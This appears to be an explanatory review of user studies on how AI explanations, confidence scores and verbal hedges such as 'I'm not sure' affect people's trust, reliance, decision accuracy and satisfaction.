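Suppose the plant app calls a currant bush a maple. The user, who planted the bush, may conclude that the app guesses at random. If the app explains that it went by the lobed leaves, the answer is still wrong, but the user can see why the app made the mistake. If the app correctly names an oak but explains that it relied mostly on the brick wall behind the tree, the explanation gives the user a complaint they didn't have before.

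*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes both effects in one university class. Some students learned that their teaching assistant had graded more harshly than other teaching assistants. The instructor promised a statistical adjustment, which comforted them, but they were upset again when the instructor announced the original and adjusted grades.

Kizilcec explains this with two theories. One is that people pay more attention to information when something has surprised them, so an explanation has more influence then. The other is that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, add an idea from the study of conversation. People normally explain themselves when something needs explaining, so an unprompted explanation may suggest that something has gone wrong.

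### A lower grade than expected

Kizilcec tested these ideas in an online course where students graded their own and one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the peer grades for harsh, lenient and unreliable graders. The analysis covered 103 students, each randomly assigned to see one of three explanations. The shortest was one sentence stating the grade and that it came from their peers. The second described the adjustment and named the statistical method. The third also showed the individual peer grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

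On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the grade the student had given themselves.

| Explanation | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade about as expected |
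|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Procedure and individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

When the explanation was one sentence long, disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others did. Describing the grading procedure closed this gap, but also showing the individual grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that these grades either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Students who saw them did feel they understood the grading less well than those who saw only the procedure.

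However, both groups contributed to closing the gap. Trust was 0.70 points higher among disappointed students who read about the procedure than among those who read one sentence, but 0.48 points lower among students whose grade was about what they expected. Kizilcec concludes that explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected, which may be right, because the groups were small. The published statistics imply about 20 students in each cell of the first row and 15 in each cell of the last. If the middle row also divided about evenly, the standard errors are roughly 0.38 for the 0.70-point difference and 0.29 for the 0.48-point difference, so either could be due to chance. Overall, though, the effect of a low grade on trust depended significantly on the explanation (p = 0.035).

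The trust score also includes a question about understanding, so explaining the procedure could raise the score without making anyone think the grade was fairer.

### Fewer matches than promised, or more

Kizilcec could not study pleasant surprises because too few students got better grades than they expected. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, created both pleasant and unpleasant surprises on a fictitious dating site. They recruited 227 single people in the US, who answered questions about themselves and what they wanted in a partner. The site told them it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user. It then delivered two, five or ten, and gave a detailed explanation of its algorithm, a brief one or none.

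The university's announcement in January 2026, Penn State's *To explain or not?*, and the paper's abstract describe the results for trust differently:

| Top picks delivered | What helped, according to Penn State | What helped, according to the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Two | A detailed explanation | A detailed explanation |
| Five, as promised | No explanation needed | A concise explanation |
| Ten | A simple explanation | A detailed explanation |

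Both accounts recommend a detailed explanation when a system does worse than expected, but they disagree about how much to explain when it does better than expected. The study had nine groups of about 25 people, too few per group to compare explanations precisely. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large.

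People may want an explanation for good news because they read the number of matches as a judgement on themselves. Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that a user who gets too few may think something is wrong with them, while a user who gets too many may think their criteria are too broad. This concern may be less common with a weather app. The experiment also varied only the number of top picks, and someone who gets two excellent matches instead of five poor ones has little reason to be dissatisfied.

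The result for under-delivery seems to contradict Kizilcec, who found that the most detailed explanation did the most damage, but the two studies added different kinds of detail. The dating site described its algorithm in more depth, whereas the course website added the individual grades behind each student's disappointing result. An explanation's content may therefore matter more than its length.

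### When detail exposes flaws

Springer and Whittaker studied what happens when an explanation shows people a system's smaller mistakes. They built the "E-meter", a web page that rated how positive or negative a text was. People wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge moved between red (negative) and green (positive). The software added up the scores of the words it recognised and ignored context.

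There were two versions. The whole-document version showed only the gauge. The word-level version also coloured individual words to show how each affected the result, which revealed nearly everything the software did.

In the first study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Some who saw only the gauge were baffled, and the coloured words helped when they appeared later. One student had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy, but then worked out that it had rated a sentence about a best friend's arrest too positively because of the words "best friend". Another had already assumed that the software counted positive and negative words, which was nearly right, but said after seeing the colours, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart".

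The second study measured this pattern with 41 online workers. The reported statistics imply that 23 used the whole-document version and 18 the word-level version. Afterwards, they rated their own writing from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), and said where on the same scale the E-meter had put it. Springer and Whittaker defined expectation violation as the difference:

V = |person's own rating − E-meter's rating, as the person perceived it|

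If someone thought their story was strongly negative (1) and the E-meter rated it slightly negative (3), V is 2. V is narrower than disconfirmation because it compares one output with the user's own judgement and doesn't involve earlier beliefs about how well the E-meter would work.

Springer and Whittaker then predicted how accurate people thought the E-meter was, on a seven-point scale:

perceived accuracy = 6.991 − 1.736·V − 1.406·W + 1.057·V·W

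Here W appears to be 0 for the whole-document version and 1 for the word-level version. Each point of mismatch lowered perceived accuracy by 1.736 points without coloured words, but by only 1.736 − 1.057 = 0.679 points with them. When there was no mismatch, however, perceived accuracy was 1.406 points lower in the word-level version.

| Mismatch, V | Predicted accuracy rating, whole-document version | Predicted accuracy rating, word-level version |
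|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.99 | 5.59 |
| 1 | 5.26 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 4.23 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 3.55 |

The lines cross at a mismatch of about 1.3 points (1.406/1.057). Compared with people who didn't see the coloured words, those who did thought the E-meter was less accurate below that point and more accurate above it.

These estimates are rough because the study had only 41 participants. The interaction coefficient is 1.057 with a standard error of 0.441, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.9. The softening effect could therefore be tiny or could cancel the damage completely. Most participants found the E-meter accurate, so the predictions for large mismatches probably depend on only a few people. The published standard errors for the other two effects also don't match their p-values and may have been mixed up. *What Are You Hiding?* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports the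 same 41 participants and the same coefficients, so it is not a replication.

The interaction may partly reflect a difference in what the two groups were rating. People who saw only the gauge had little to judge it by except whether it agreed with them, so their ratings of how far off it was and how accurate it was measured nearly the same thing, and the two correlated at −0.90. The word-level group was also judging the coloured words. They could agree with the gauge and disagree with the colours, or the reverse, which would weaken the link between mismatch and perceived accuracy even if the explanation had reassured nobody.

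The comments show that it is hard to divide people into the reassured and the disillusioned. One participant complained that the E-meter had treated "thrilled" as very positive in the phrase "I was not thrilled", but also said that, despite several mistakes, it "did a good job on the whole".

A lower rating can be justified. In tests, the software's formula explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods, so a near-perfect rating was too generous. Someone who learned that the software misread "not thrilled" had found a real weakness and had good reason to doubt its result for the next story. Users who plan to act on the results should welcome that doubt, though a company may not.

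### Do explanations make people more satisfied?

The peer-grading and dating experiments measured trust, and the E-meter studies mainly measured perceived accuracy. Neither they nor the explanation studies behind the original claim show whether people were more satisfied.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, did measure satisfaction. They showed 599 people 18 chatbot responses each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. Some responses were correct and others contained invented information. Depending on the group, the chatbot never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Some people saw only a short refusal, while others also read that the chatbot had found too little or conflicting information.

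Nahar and colleagues found that explanations made people more satisfied with a chatbot's refusals when these were rare, but not when they were frequent. Rare refusals are presumably more surprising, so this fits the idea that explanations help most when something unexpected happens. Alternatively, people may accept "I couldn't find enough information" once but treat it as an excuse after hearing it several times. The researchers did not measure what people expected of the chatbot, so they can't distinguish between these accounts.

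The benefit was also limited, because even with explanations, people whose chatbot occasionally refused were slightly less satisfied on average than people whose chatbot always answered. Participants also preferred invented answers to refusals, although they rated the invented answers as less accurate than correct ones. A team that judged explanations by satisfaction alone could therefore favour a chatbot that invents answers.

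An apology can also include an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, then chose between two apologies. Each apology either said only "I'm sorry", expressed sympathy or explained the cause. People generally preferred the explanation. But they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of a stereotype, and they had no clear preference when it had invented a source.

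Participants stated preferences about someone else's conversation. Every apology also came with a successful correction, so the study can't show whether an explanation would satisfy a user whose problem remained unsolved, or how much an apology adds to fixing the mistake.

### Feeling surer without deciding better

People may like an explanation and feel more certain after reading it, but still make the same decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* separates the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In one of its experiments, 27 students solved puzzles by finding the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a written argument or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

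| Stage | Correct answers | Students' confidence in their answer, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it didn't improve their accuracy further. It also didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. When students had first disagreed with an AI that was wrong, they were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation. The rise in confidence was small and may have come partly from a third look at the puzzle, since no group got a third look without an explanation.

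Explanations can improve decisions in other tasks. In another experiment in the same paper, 80 people answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who read explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes. A reader can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, which is harder when the argument describes shapes in words. But the explanations for the logic questions came from a newer model, so the task may not account for the whole difference between the experiments.

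People may not check an explanation even when they can. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bars showing how qualities such as English skills and final grades had affected each score. When a score was wrong, the bars were wrong too. For example, they showed one applicant's English lowering the score, although the CV said the applicant was fluent. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to help participants notice the errors.

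People found the wrong scores less expected, trusted the algorithm less after seeing them and moved further from them in their own ratings. But the bars didn't make the wrong scores more surprising. People who saw the bars felt they understood the algorithm better, and stayed closer to its wrong scores than people who didn't. The reported correlation implies a difference of about three points on a 100-point scale. This result was exploratory, but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

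The hiring experiment complicates a proposal in *What Are You Hiding?*, where Springer and Whittaker suggest that a system should explain itself only when it detects that it has surprised someone. This would spare contented users distracting detail. Kizilcec likewise suggests giving confused users an explanation of the procedure. But a surprised user may have just noticed a real mistake, and a merely plausible explanation could lead them to drop a correct objection. Showing the algorithm's reading of the applicant's English beside the matching line of the CV would make the mistake easier to confirm, though Hunsicker and colleagues did not test that design. Explaining only after a surprise would also miss people who accept a wrong score because they expected it.

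## What happens when displayed confidence does not match accuracy?

People accept more of an AI system's wrong answers when its confidence scores are too high, and reject more of its right answers when the scores are too low. In both cases, they usually make worse decisions than they would with accurate scores. Whether they also trust the system less depends largely on whether they find out about its mistakes. Hardly any of the experiments measured satisfaction.

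Users tend to notice failures caused by overconfidence, but they rarely complain about good advice lost to underconfidence. If the plant app identifies a shrub as a currant with 95% confidence and it turns out to be a gooseberry, the user will probably feel let down. One such mistake doesn't show that the app is overconfident, because even a calibrated app would be wrong on one in twenty answers marked 95%. If the app instead gives a correct answer a score of 30%, the user may ignore it and never learn that it was right.

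### Do people notice that the scores are wrong?

In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They judged ten practice photographs and then 30 more, without learning which answers were right. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, and only its average confidence score differed. A second experiment with another 126 people added a warning and feedback during practice.

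| | Underconfident AI (average score 60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the AI's type, no support | 29% | – | 26% |
| Recognised it, with warning and feedback | 76% | – | 74% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, no support | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Switched, with warning and feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, no support | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
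| Gain, with warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without support, people lost about 40% of the benefit they could have had from the AI when its average confidence score was ten percentage points off from its accuracy. Most of them thought the scores were about right. When choosing between three descriptions of the AI, they recognised a miscalibrated one slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

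Li and colleagues also report rates of over-reliance (misuse) and under-reliance (disuse). Misuse was 28% with the calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. Disuse was 73% with the calibrated AI and 83% with the underconfident one. These rates can't be simple shares of all the wrong and right advice, because people who took only 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice could not have switched 57% of the time. They are still useful for comparing the groups.

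### Why didn't the warning help?

In the second experiment, people read that their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. They then got feedback on each practice photograph and on the AI's overall accuracy. Even so, about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI described it wrongly afterwards.

People who learned that their AI was overconfident adopted less of its incorrect advice (misuse fell from 41% to 32%). But they also rejected more of its correct advice (disuse rose from 73% to 80%), so their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as good as before.

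People who were warned that the AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who weren't (4.4 against 5.0), even though the warning meant that the AI was right more often than its scores suggested. They also didn't switch to its answers significantly more often. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI somewhat as they would a coworker, so overconfidence looks like arrogance and underconfidence looks like a lack of skill.

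The wording of the warnings may have contributed, because both gave an example in which confidence and accuracy differed by 20 percentage points, twice the real gap. In the overconfidence example, the AI claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Someone who took this literally would have discounted the overconfident AI too much. The experiment also can't show whether the warning or the feedback reduced trust, because everyone got both.

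*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 systematic review, concludes that misleading confidence tends to produce either over-reliance or lower trust. The two experiments suggest that people follow the scores when they can't see the mistakes, but become suspicious of the whole system when they learn the scores are misleading.

### What do misleading labels do?

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, used confidence labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice, which they presented as an AI's, to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

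On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice, meaning that right advice was labelled "high" or wrong advice was labelled "low". On seven puzzles the label was misleading, with right advice labelled "low" or wrong advice labelled "high", and on the remaining five it was "medium". People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

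Everyone in the experiment used the same AI, whose labels were misleading almost as often as they were accurate, so it did not compare a calibrated product with a miscalibrated one. Fregosi and colleagues classified each label by checking it against the correct answer, which a real system can't do. Even a perfectly calibrated system gives high confidence scores to some wrong answers. The experiment mainly shows that people followed the labels. Anyone who accepts only confident advice will do well when that advice is right and badly when it is wrong.

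Underconfident advice did more harm here than overconfident advice. When people started with a wrong answer and got right advice marked "low", they were much more likely to keep their answer than to switch. When the right advice was marked "high", they were more likely to switch. But when people started with the right answer and got wrong advice marked "high", most kept their own answer. People also seldom started with the right answer, so confident mistakes had fewer chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The labels appeared on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

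Other recent experiments found that confidence had less influence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), confidence did not strongly predict whether people answering questions with AI switched answers. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), people given wrong advice were right 40% of the time when it came with high confidence and 45% of the time when it came with low confidence, but the effect of confidence was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

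### How long do people remember confident errors?

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to follow trust over time. People saw 60 questions with an AI's answers and confidence scores. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned whether the answer was right. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could look up the answers.

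On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence scores were mostly higher when it was right. After the tenth question, one group saw five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, and another saw five right answers with scores of 40% or less. Both groups then got 45 normal questions. A control group saw normal questions throughout.

The confident errors reduced average bets to about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group. Bets fell less among people who had seen right answers with low confidence scores, but their earnings fell nearly as much. After the misleading questions, people earned about 4.2 cents per question if the AI had been underconfident and 4.0 cents if it had been overconfident, compared with 5.2 cents in the control group. A company that monitored only lost trust could easily miss the harm from underconfidence.

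Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table shows some of the results.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
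| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error didn't significantly reduce bets. After five confident errors, people eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as the control group did, but still bet about 1.5 cents less than that group. Their understanding of the AI seems to have recovered before their willingness to risk money on it. Some of the apparent recovery after nine errors may be an artifact of averaging, if the average up to question 40 includes the misleading questions.

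A bet is an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because people were betting on their own judgement and could, for example, bet ten cents that the AI was wrong. A low bet may therefore mean that a person no longer knew how to read the scores, not that they thought the AI was bad. The game also took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether people would still be cautious the next day.

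Confident errors on one kind of question also reduced trust in the AI on another. In a further experiment, the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind of question and 0.5 cents on the other.

### Can people learn to correct the scores?

People can learn to correct for confidence scores that are consistently too high or too low if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour in a set of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so people could only go by the AI's confidence. After each judgement, they learned whether the AI had been right.

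| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten rounds | Correct judgements, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the study, people did as well with overconfident or underconfident AI confidence scores as with standard ones. Reversed scores, which were high when the AI was wrong, were much harder to learn to use. About 44% of people in that group never learned to use them well, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

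Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's confidence score and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. b is their baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean about 65%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, b had dropped to −1.9 and they took the same score to mean about 13%.

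After each round, b changes in proportion to how wrong the person was:

new b = old b + α · (g − v)

The outcome g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With the starting values, a score of 90% makes a person about 89% sure that the AI is right. For the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. A confident error therefore lowers b by 0.46 × 0.89, or about 0.41, while a confident success raises it by only 0.29 × 0.11, or about 0.03. This may help explain why a few confident errors did so much damage in the betting game.

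The dots experiment was unusually easy for participants to learn from. The AI's scores differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and participants got feedback immediately. In the betting game, the errors came in a short burst and then stopped, so there was no steady bias to correct. Users of real products often get feedback late or never, and are more like the people in the first photograph experiment, who mostly took the scores at face value.

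### Can inflated confidence be useful?

In an experiment described in Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, people made better decisions when the researchers exaggerated an AI's confidence. They answered questions with two options, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. The exaggeration may have helped because people often give too little weight to good advice, so a push towards following it can improve their decisions. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't examine how people respond over time, after seeing the AI be confidently wrong.

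Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether calibrating an AI changes how people respond to its predictions. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibration did not significantly change people's trust ratings or how closely their choices followed the AI's predictions.

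That may be because the original scores were off by only about nine percentage points on average for rain and six for loans. Each person saw 20 cases, which is too few to notice an error of that size.

Nizri and colleagues also tried stretching the calibrated scores to offset how people misjudge probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the researchers' setting, a stated 90% feels like roughly 79%, so their display would show about 90% when the true chance was 80%. Participants' choices followed the stretched scores more closely than the plain calibrated ones, but participants didn't report more trust.

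However, following a prediction more closely doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Stretching also spreads the scores over a wider range, which tends to strengthen a correlation even if people respond to probabilities exactly as before. It also differs from the overconfidence that Li and colleagues studied in the photograph experiment, where the overconfident AI's scores were all higher. Stretching lowers low scores and raises high ones, so people can still tell strong predictions from weak ones.

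### Is a score better than no score?

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people identified objects in 192 distorted images, first alone and then with help from one of three image classifiers. Some people saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

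| Classifier | Effect of the display on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of changing one's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as good as people | No significant effect | 41% higher |
| Better than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy are smaller. If people were right 70% of the time without the display, their accuracy would fall to about 64% with the worst classifier and rise to about 73% with the best.

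The display made people change their answers more often with the least accurate classifier. With the most accurate one, it probably helped them see when the AI was unsure and they should keep their own answer. The least accurate classifier also had the worst-calibrated scores, so its shading may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of poor accuracy from that of poor calibration. Seeing 15 alternatives could also have prompted people to reconsider, whatever the shading. On average, people still improved on their first answers with all three classifiers, with or without the display.

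A study of breast-cancer diagnosis is harder to interpret. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose ultrasound images with an AI that was about 81% accurate. At first the AI gave only a diagnosis. Later stages added probabilities, and then the location of the suspected tumour.

Clinicians trusted the AI less when its confidence was below 90% than in the stage without scores, by about 0.16 points on a five-point scale. They also took about 50% longer to decide. According to the paper's abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase in the results was only 0.10 points and not statistically significant.

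Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence reduced diagnostic performance by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), which they attribute to over-reliance. Performance fell much more with low confidence, by 8.7 points, but they report this fall as not significant (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be correct, the high-confidence estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, whereas the two estimates were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. They would be about equally precise for performance too if the two p-values had been swapped by mistake. Only the fall with low confidence would then be significant, leaving no evidence for over-reliance.

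Low confidence might not have caused that fall either, because the AI is likely to be least sure about the images that are hardest to diagnose. Hard images could also explain the extra time and some of the lost trust. All clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison.

### Were people less satisfied?

None of these experiments asked people directly how satisfied they were. The closest evidence on unmet expectations comes from *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), which analysed written comments from 130 people who checked an AI's labels on pictures of cats and dogs. They had 15 seconds for each page of 15 pictures. They started with a ten-dollar bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with the wrong label.

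A green border meant that the AI was at least 80% confident, and a yellow one meant less. For some people, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes, while for others it was high whether the AI was right or wrong. People with the useful borders could rely on them to work quickly. One participant was losing money until they "decided to just use the machine learning algorithm" and check only the yellow pictures.

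People with the better-calibrated AI wrote roughly half as many comments about unmet expectations and half as many expressing negative emotions, and they expressed less distrust. This fits the idea that misleading confidence disappoints people, but Meyers and colleagues report no significance tests. They looked for differences of at least 30% in the number of comments, and differences that large can easily arise by chance when few people mention a subject. People with the better-calibrated AI also wrote fewer comments about expectations being met, so they may simply have written less about expectations.

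An AI's low confidence can be unexpected to users. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) gave another 130 people a similar task. They predicted that people would think less of an AI that was unsure about cats and dogs, which it had been trained to recognise, than of one that was unsure about other animals, such as squirrels. People felt they understood the AI better when its low-confidence errors involved other animals, but they didn't rate its performance significantly higher or feel significantly more willing to rely on it.

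| Outcome | Effect of misleading confidence |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | No direct measure; slightly lower usefulness ratings (Fregosi and colleagues) and more comments about unmet expectations (Meyers and colleagues) |
| Trust | No clear change without feedback, lower with a warning and feedback (Li and colleagues); lower bets after confident errors (Dhuliawala and colleagues) |
| Reliance | More switching to an overconfident AI and less to an underconfident one (Li and colleagues) |
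| Accuracy | Smaller gains from the AI's help (Li and colleagues; Fregosi and colleagues), though people can adapt with steady feedback (Li and Steyvers) |

In the logic puzzles, people rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. Advice averaged 2.21 when its confidence label matched its accuracy and 2.09 when the label was misleading. The difference between high-confidence advice (2.48) and low-confidence advice (1.87) was about five times as large. How confident the advice appeared therefore seemed to affect ratings much more than whether that confidence was justified. If satisfaction works the same way, a company could raise its ratings by inflating its confidence scores, at least until users discovered the mistakes.

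## How do people respond when a chatbot says it is unsure?

People are less likely to follow a chatbot's answer when it begins with "I'm not sure, but", and in the main experiment on such phrases, this helped them get more answers right. They also tend to think less of an answer that comes with doubt, and they are least satisfied when the chatbot declines to answer. Admitting doubt might help later, when an answer turns out to be wrong, but nearly all the evidence comes from single sessions.

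### What is different about a chatbot?

A plant app chooses from a list of species, so a score of 80% beside "field maple" has a clear meaning. A chatbot asked why a currant bush is losing its leaves may reply with four paragraphs of advice about watering, fungus, pruning and soil, some of it wrong. A single score for that reply could mean the chance that the main diagnosis is right or the share of the advice that is correct.

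The way an answer is written also affects how people judge it. A person who writes a fluent, detailed explanation usually knows the subject, because such an explanation is hard to write without that knowledge. Chatbots, however, write just as fluently when they are wrong.

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which may not reflect any calculated probability. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve this. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared models on medical questions and found that Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration.

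### What do readers think the model knows?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence with readers' impressions of it. They calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the letters A to D. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true". Then 301 people read questions and a model's explanations, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

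The researchers looked for two gaps between readers and the model. There is a calibration gap if readers' confidence matches the model's accuracy less well than the model's own confidence does, and a discrimination gap if readers are worse than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, when the model is right 60% of the time, is well calibrated but can't tell which answers to reject.

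People given the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

People may overestimate chatbots' accuracy less in everyday use than they did in this study. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence ranged fairly evenly from low to high, and the three models, all much weaker than current ones, got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who had used chatbots for easier questions had good reason to expect higher accuracy. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations were more convincing.

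In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations with low-, medium- or high-confidence wording at three lengths. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence score. The scores therefore contained useful information that the ordinary explanations left out. Because the experiment mixed matching and mismatched wording, it only estimates how people would respond to a chatbot whose wording always matched.

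### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment that most later work on verbal uncertainty builds on, in which 404 people answered medical questions. When the AI's answers began with first-person expressions such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

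Impersonal expressions such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Two phrases with almost the same effect can fall on either side of the significance threshold, so this doesn't show that impersonal hedges fail, or even that first-person ones work better. A real difference would make sense, though, because "It's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree, whereas "I'm not sure" is plainly about this answer.

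People also draw fine distinctions between phrases that a writer might use interchangeably. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
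| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be four responses and could easily be chance. The gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is much too large to be chance. A chatbot that says "I'm not sure" about answers with a 60% chance of being right would lead most people to ignore useful information.

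A hedge also has to appear on the answers that need it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges that the researchers placed on all of the AI's wrong messages and no others with hedges triggered by the AI's own uncertainty. With perfect placement, people accepted 34% of the wrong messages, compared with 59% without hedges. Their acceptance of correct messages hardly changed (74% against 79%).

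Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong messages and by about 18 points on correct messages overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but with so few messages, the experiment could have missed a real effect. People seem to have become a little more doubtful of everything, which is much less useful than doubting the mistakes. No real product can match the perfect placement, because the researchers used the correct answers to place those hedges.

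### Labels, percentages and sources

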